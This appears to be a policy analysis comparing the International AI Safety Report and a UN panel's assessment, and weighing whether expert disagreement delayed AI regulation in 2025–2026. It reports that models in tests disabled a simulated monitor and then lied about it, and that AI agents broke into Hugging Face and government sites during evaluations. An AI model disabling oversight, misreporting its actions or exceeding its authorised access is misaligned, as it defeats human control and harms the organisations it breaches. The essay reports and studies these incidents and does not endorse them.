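The three texts below differ in how much dispute they report.

| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Some experts think a slowdown is by far the most likely, others that extremely rapid progress is possible or likely | By 2030, progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate; little consensus on which is most likely | Improvement has not slowed and may be accelerating |
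| Loss of control | Could emerge, but researchers debate how likely it is | Current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level required; opinion on likelihood "varies greatly" | The risk grows significantly as systems gain autonomy, and reliable methods of control are lacking |
| Biological misuse | Could emerge, but researchers debate how likely it is | AI matches or beats experts on many tests of relevant knowledge; the effect on actual risk is substantially uncertain | AI is lowering the expertise required; the extent of the risk is poorly understood |

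Bengio and colleagues consider **loss of control** scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. They say this would require systems with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. The laboratory evidence on ability is mixed. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they often lost track of long tasks.

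The report concludes, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lack the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control. It says some experts find loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so great. It attributes the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. These are mostly causal beliefs and forecasts, which Koçak and colleagues also identified as the main roots of the debate.

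The United Nations panel is blunter, writing that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Its section on agents omits the experts who consider loss of control implausible, although documenting disagreement is part of the panel's mandate. A skeptic such as Narayanan could accept most of the section and still doubt that the result will be a catastrophe.

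On **biological misuse**, experts agree more about test results than about what they mean. The Safety Report cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Other studies compared people who had AI help with people who had only the internet. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but a newer one from Anthropic found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks resembling steps in acquiring a weapon. The Safety Report calls for larger studies to confirm this. Some experts argue that novices would still struggle to obtain equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures.

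More discussion is unlikely to settle this question, because researchers can't freely collect the evidence. A realistic experiment might break national security laws or the treaty that bans biological weapons, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. The UN panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about biological misuse by non-state actors, and its mandate excludes state weapons programs.

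On the **pace of progress**, the Safety Report uses four scenarios that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, developed for 2030. Each has a historical parallel:

- **Progress stalls**, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. AI systems still need close human support and make unreliable helpers on long tasks.
- **Progress slows**, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s. AI systems become useful assistants.
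- **Progress continues**, as computer chips kept improving for five decades. AI systems can do many professional tasks that take a person a month.
- **Progress accelerates**, as DNA sequencing did from 2000 to 2020. AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work.

The UN panel describes a single path through short-, medium- and long-term stages, ending with self-improving systems and "exponential acceleration of the technology". It mentions shortages of energy and good data as obstacles but includes no scenario in which progress stalls. The panel may have left out slower possibilities for brevity, since its preliminary report also covers education, farming, children's rights and neglected languages. But a reader who saw only the UN text would learn much less about the dispute.

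Even if experts agreed about the pace of AI progress, they would still disagree about its effects. The UN panel cites a survey in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters forecast American productivity growth. The vast majority of their disagreement remained when they assumed the same rate of AI progress. They differed mainly over how labor markets would absorb the technology.

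### Whether the wording became firmer

Between the two full editions, the experts became more confident about what AI systems can do. In the second edition, they report more advanced planning, more ability to undermine oversight, and more evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks. They also write that developments during 2025 largely matched the rapid trajectories described in the first.

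The reports gained evidence about what AI systems can do without becoming similarly confident about how likely a catastrophe is. The 2024 report said that researchers debate the likelihood of loss of control, and the 2026 report said that opinion on it varies greatly. People can still dispute whether systems would use their abilities or get the chance to. Answers from participants in the adversarial collaboration likewise imply that evidence of dangerous capabilities would not resolve most of their disagreement.

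### Whether the reports can support any policy

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible without saying how probable each one is, so readers can give the most weight to whichever suits them. Legislators can quote the scenario in which progress stalls to argue for postponing a rule, or the one in which it accelerates to argue for passing it.

In response, the report recommends that officials prepare for several outcomes, because they could either underestimate new capabilities or overreact to advances with little practical effect. This is good advice for a measure that would be worthwhile in every scenario. It is less helpful for an expensive rule that is worthwhile only if progress accelerates, because officials then need to know how likely acceleration is.

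The experts narrow the range in a few places. They judge that shortages of energy and chips probably won't stop the growth of computing power for the largest models before 2030, if investment continues. That weakens the argument that a legislature can wait because AI will soon run out of electricity. They also cite a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI progress would soon triple in speed, fitting the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. An official can use those estimates, and the two groups disagree far less about this than about extinction.

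Review by so many people doesn't catch every inconsistency. In the same chapter, the summary says the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text says roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. That trend is fivefold growth a year, which comes to 125-fold after three years and about 3,100-fold after five. An official who copied the summary would understate the projected growth by a factor of about 25.

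### Bengio's role in both projects

Bengio has strong public views on AI risk. He supported California's SB 1047 and coauthored the September 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion. A skeptical official might reasonably wonder whether someone with these views can lead both assessments neutrally.

The list of contributors is a partial answer. Narayanan has been a senior adviser to the Safety Report since the interim version, and his coauthor Sayash Kapoor helped write both full editions. The second edition includes the view that catastrophic loss of control is implausible and gives reasons for that view, such as that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio has also said the experts aim to handle disagreement with "intellectual honesty". But an adviser can object to a passage without getting it changed, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

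At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, had already worked on the Safety Report as writers, advisers or government nominees. The panel also cites the report's 2026 edition, including for its account of the evidence dilemma and its warning that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. Because of this overlap, officials learn less when the two groups agree than they would if separate experts had reached the same conclusion from separate evidence.

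### How quickly the findings go out of date

Work on the first edition ended on December 5, 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. He added a note reminding readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

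The second edition became outdated just as quickly. It cites a forecast of an even chance that AI would score 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Five months after the edition was published, the UN panel reported a top score of 88% on FrontierMath. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the forecast was clearly far too cautious.

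Cybersecurity also changed in ways that a report written in late 2025 could not have included. The UN panel says that advanced models helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

The Safety Report team published shorter Key Updates between its two full editions to reduce the lag, and the UN panel intends to revise its work throughout the year. Updates can keep information about capabilities current. They are less useful where research is slow, as with biological misuse, because the writers can't summarize unfinished studies.

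### The price of leaving out recommendations

Neither group is supposed to tell governments what to do. This probably made it easier for experts nominated by rival governments, including the United States and China in 2025, to work on the same document. It also means that the Safety Report often describes legislators' options without recommending one. For example, it explains that governments could restrict AI tools for biology or support their development, and that restrictions might hamper medical research, but it doesn't say which option is better.

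Officials can get recommendations elsewhere, as California did from Governor Newsom's expert group. An international group can then settle what facts it can, while each government decides how much risk to accept. But this works only where governments have the experts to make that decision, and the UN panel reports that most, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

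The UN panel comes closer to giving advice. Its members write that AI agents are a change that "demands action", call for legal incentives for safer systems, and describe a UN-based forum as "one promising option" for talks between governments and developers. The forum would give the UN a larger role, so governments that already distrust it may see the suggestion as self-interested. Neutrality has not secured universal acceptance either, as the American vote and the lack of an American adviser show.

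### What governments did with the reports

The clearest use of the report in legislation so far is the California committee analysis that quoted the 2025 edition in support of SB 53. The governor was already inclined to support such a bill, so it is hard to say how much the report contributed.

Other examples are closer to publicity. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the findings would inform discussions at India's AI summit that month. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote a foreword stressing fair access to data and computing power as well as safety. An Australian government page about the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the country's adviser and notes that the report makes no policy recommendations. These examples show that governments know about the work, but not that it changed a decision.

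UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the expert findings to urge governments to act. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he presented the panel as a way to help close the "AI knowledge gap". At the launch, he said "the science is here" and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel had listed seven subjects on which it couldn't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, biological misuse and whether existing rules work. Guterres treated incomplete evidence as enough to act on, a policy judgment that the panel's mandate left to others.

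The United Nations presented the report five days before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for July 6 and 7 in Geneva. That gives governments very little time to study the assessment and revise their positions, so the dialogue is a poor test of whether the findings can persuade anyone. The comprehensive report in 2027 will allow a better test.

None of these cases shows a government reversing its position because of a report. The most visible change between the two editions of the Safety Report was the American withdrawal, and the change of administration is a more likely cause than anything the experts wrote.

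No one has measured whether the experts changed their own minds, either. The organizers of the 2022 tournament recorded participants' forecasts before and after their discussions, but neither international group describes doing so. Contributors may have persuaded one another, or may only have found wording that everyone could tolerate. Bengio could find out by asking each contributor for a few private forecasts before drafting begins and again after the final review. Researchers could test the effect on readers by repeating Lee's experiment on officials with the executive summary in place of a single sentence.

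## How much of the delay disagreement explains

Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly did not fit the idea that disagreement among experts delays AI rules. If it does, we would expect governments that hear from the same experts to delay to a similar degree, rules to arrive sooner as experts come to agree, and officials who postpone a rule to cite the dispute at least sometimes.

### One dispute, very different laws

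Officials in Brussels, London, Washington and the American state capitals could all read the same international reports, but by late 2026 their governments' AI policies still differed widely.

| Government | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026; duties for high-risk uses postponed |
| California | SB 53, and further AI laws in September 2026 |
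| New York | RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI bill in the government's September 2026 update |
| US federal government | Voluntary testing before release, a voluntary accord with six companies, and opposition to state laws |

All these governments faced the same expert disagreement, so it can't explain why they acted differently. It could still have slowed each of them or weakened each law, but the details don't fit that claim well.

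The EU went ahead with its rules for general-purpose models, the systems at the center of the dispute about catastrophe. It postponed its requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The chance of human extinction has little bearing on rules for hiring software. If disagreement about catastrophe were the main cause of delay, the EU would more likely have postponed the rules for general-purpose models.

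Britain is also a difficult case for the claim that disagreement explains the delay. The British government's AI institute helps to run the International AI Safety Report, so ministers presumably know at least as much about the science as legislators in New York. They still had no frontier AI bill in September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

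In the United States, the federal government opposes state AI laws that have nothing to do with catastrophe. For example, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Department of Justice intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A consensus about extinction risk would not have changed the case for or against that law.

Where legislators did pass rules for frontier developers, they asked for fairly little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a system already in use. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough". If expert disagreement affected all these governments, the effect probably shows in how much their laws require, though lobbying could have produced the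 same result.

### When leading developers asked for a slower pace

In the summer of 2026, officials had real incidents to consider as well as theories. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents also intruded into an Australian government portal and several American government sites.

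More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. Mark Zuckerberg did not, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and citing Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

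These executives' agreement is an imperfect test of whether agreement produces rules. They might gain commercially if their rivals also had to slow down, and they agreed on pace but not on a probability of catastrophe. But opponents of regulation had long warned that it would hurt AI companies, and that warning is less persuasive when the heads of several of those companies ask for restraint.

President Trump was not persuaded. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that two days after Amodei's essay, he claimed that the industry was already regulated and that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". In a phone call that month to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, Trump said of the idea that AI would take over the world, "The whole thing is a hoax." Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*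 adds that he accused AI's critics of playing into the hands of people who didn't want it to succeed, possibly including China.

Congress did no better. In mid-September, senators had three proposals, which were John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of them to advance. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the chance to act before them "essentially shut". By September 29, talks on a bipartisan bill had also stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

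That day Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. On September 30 an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so neither that disclosure nor the executives' appeals can have prompted it. California's new laws that month aren't evidence of an effect either, because legislators had been working on the bills before Amodei published his essay.

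Growing agreement among developers produced promises, but by early December the federal government still had no binding safety rules for frontier models. Eleven weeks is very little time to pass a law, though, and California needed a year after the 2024 veto. The delay shows that agreement among executives doesn't bring quick federal action, but such agreement could still have an effect in 2027.

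### What did move Washington

The federal government had already taken a small step in June, after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed alarmed officials. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration, in which one side stressed that advanced models could greatly speed up cyberattacks.

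The order that followed told agencies to build a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Even so, Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, consider the order the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance up to that point.

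In TechTarget, Kinza Yasar contrasts the June order with the MIT-led Delphi study, whose participants gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. The order dealt with cyberattacks and national security, but not with job losses or the concentration of power, which also worried those experts. Yasar argues that governments respond first to dangers that fall under an existing security agency, because someone already has the job of dealing with them. That would explain the order better than a change in expert opinion would.

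Trump's language softened after the November 3 elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. In a CBS interview broadcast on November 8, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and agreed to work with Democrats on them, but said he would not accept rules that left the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* noted that it remained unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. Eleven days later, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

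The timing suggests that losing an election affected him more than hearing from Amodei and Altman, though the incidents and the executives' warnings may have helped make AI an election issue. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would protect households from some of the costs of powering data centers. Voters can see those costs on their electricity bills, so politicians had a reason to act regardless of what experts thought about superintelligence.

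The United States and China also reached agreements without settling the scientific dispute. In September they set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to nearly identical government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterward he announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

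None of these measures restricts what a company may build. They cost little, and the two governments could agree on them without first agreeing on the chance of catastrophe. A slowdown would be harder to agree on. In July the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown to delay superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* lists a gridlocked Congress and tension with China among the obstacles, and one of the proposal's authors accepted that its audience would probably not listen.

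### The reasons officials gave

Seven official texts and statements from July 2025 to November 2026 give a rough idea of how the federal government justified favoring speed or resisting rules. For the Action Plan and the two executive orders, the table shows the opening justification. Ernest Chiang posted the copy of the Action Plan used here. The orders are the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

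| Text or statement | Reason given |
|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The United States is in a race and must have the most powerful systems |
| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | American leadership in AI brings security and economic dominance, and government should remove barriers to it |
| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | The country leads because it refuses to "stifle" innovation with burdensome rules |
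| Trump's call to Huang, September 2026 | The danger is a hoax, and the country must beat China |
| Trump's statement of September 14, 2026 | The industry is already regulated, and a smart president is enough |
| Trump's CBS interview, November 2026 | The risks are manageable, and rules must not put the country behind China |
| Trump's speech in Shenzhen, November 2026 | The technology is "almost completely good", and regulation would stifle it |

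None of the seven gives scientific uncertainty or disagreement among experts as the reason. Six mention American leadership or the race with China. Trump came closest to the scientific dispute in the CBS interview, when Ross Douthat reminded him that some industry leaders put a 10% chance on AI destroying humanity. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, he replied that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was less real than people say. Trump claimed to know that the risk was manageable, while someone who thinks experts are divided would say that nobody knows how large it is.

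The count is small and covers one administration, so it isn't evidence about British ministers, for example. In California, Lofgren and Eshoo did cite disagreement in 2024, and Newsom cited missing evidence. Officials may also leave out a reason that influences them. The dispute may have helped Trump without his mentioning it, as with the New York lobbyists.

The reasons officials do give can be misleading too. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A government that resisted safety rules mainly to stay ahead of China would have had good reason to refuse these sales.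 Bessent describes the H200 as a second-tier chip and says China has ordered few, so officials may have considered the sales harmless. But the case suggests that a powerful company's wishes can matter more than the race with China.

### Other explanations for the delay

**Industry influence** fits much of the record, including the chip sales and the preference for voluntary measures. It fits less well with September, when several leading companies wanted a slower pace and Trump refused, though a president can be close to some companies and still ignore others that want something different. Industry influence also isn't always decisive. After a spying scandal involving Nvidia, the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centers abroad, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to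 the annual defense bill.

Partisanship explains less of the delay than it might seem to. Kennedy and Hawley are Republicans, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists Republican Texas alongside California and New York among the states whose AI laws will continue to set the baseline for companies. The parties differ more clearly over how far federal law should override state law. The White House asked Congress earlier in 2026 to override much of state AI law, while Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. In November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican coauthor, Jay Obernolte,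 had not signed on to the new version.

Congressional procedure is another obstacle. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Even if they all backed a safety bill, they would need four Republican senators to pass it. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) therefore predicts that Congress will investigate and withhold money more readily than it will make new AI policy.

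If briefings persuaded senators at the same rate as state legislators in Zelizer's experiment, briefing all 44 Republican senators would win over about two. So even a scientific consensus, explained well to every senator, might not produce enough votes.

Some of the delay comes from ordinary political disputes that researchers couldn't settle by agreeing with one another. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own committees' authority.

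### Undecided officials and costly rules

Expert disagreement therefore explains little of the federal delay in 2025 and 2026. It more plausibly explains part of the difference between the rules governments have adopted and the stricter ones that remain proposals.

The strictest American proposals would make developers liable for harm, require independent audits before a release, or let the government halt a model that poses a catastrophic risk. In the earlier worked example, a costly measure is worthwhile if the concerned group's estimate is right but a waste of money if the skeptics' is, so officials considering such a measure have reason to care which group is right. Democrats mostly agree that AI needs guardrails but disagree about licensing, liability, taxes and whether AI companies should need a federal charter, as banks do. They might choose more easily if researchers agreed on how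 large the danger is and which of these measures would reduce it.

However, costly rules also attract the most lobbying, so the same pattern could appear even if all the experts agreed. The chip restrictions could cost Nvidia a great deal, but they gained support from both parties within weeks because politicians already agreed that China was a threat. This is some evidence that agreement about a danger helps a costly rule advance, though the agreement was among politicians rather than experts, and a scandal had also pushed them to act.

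Disagreement should also matter most to officials who haven't yet taken a side. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to ask their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies what went wrong, and then advise Congress. Fong's research suggests that colleagues may follow them. If those contacts disagree about whether the next break-in by AI agents is an early sign of lost control or the result of a badly configured test, members could reasonably want an investigation before they vote on liability or licensing. They would have much less reason to postpone a rule requiring companies to report such incidents, because the reports would help them find out which explanation is right.
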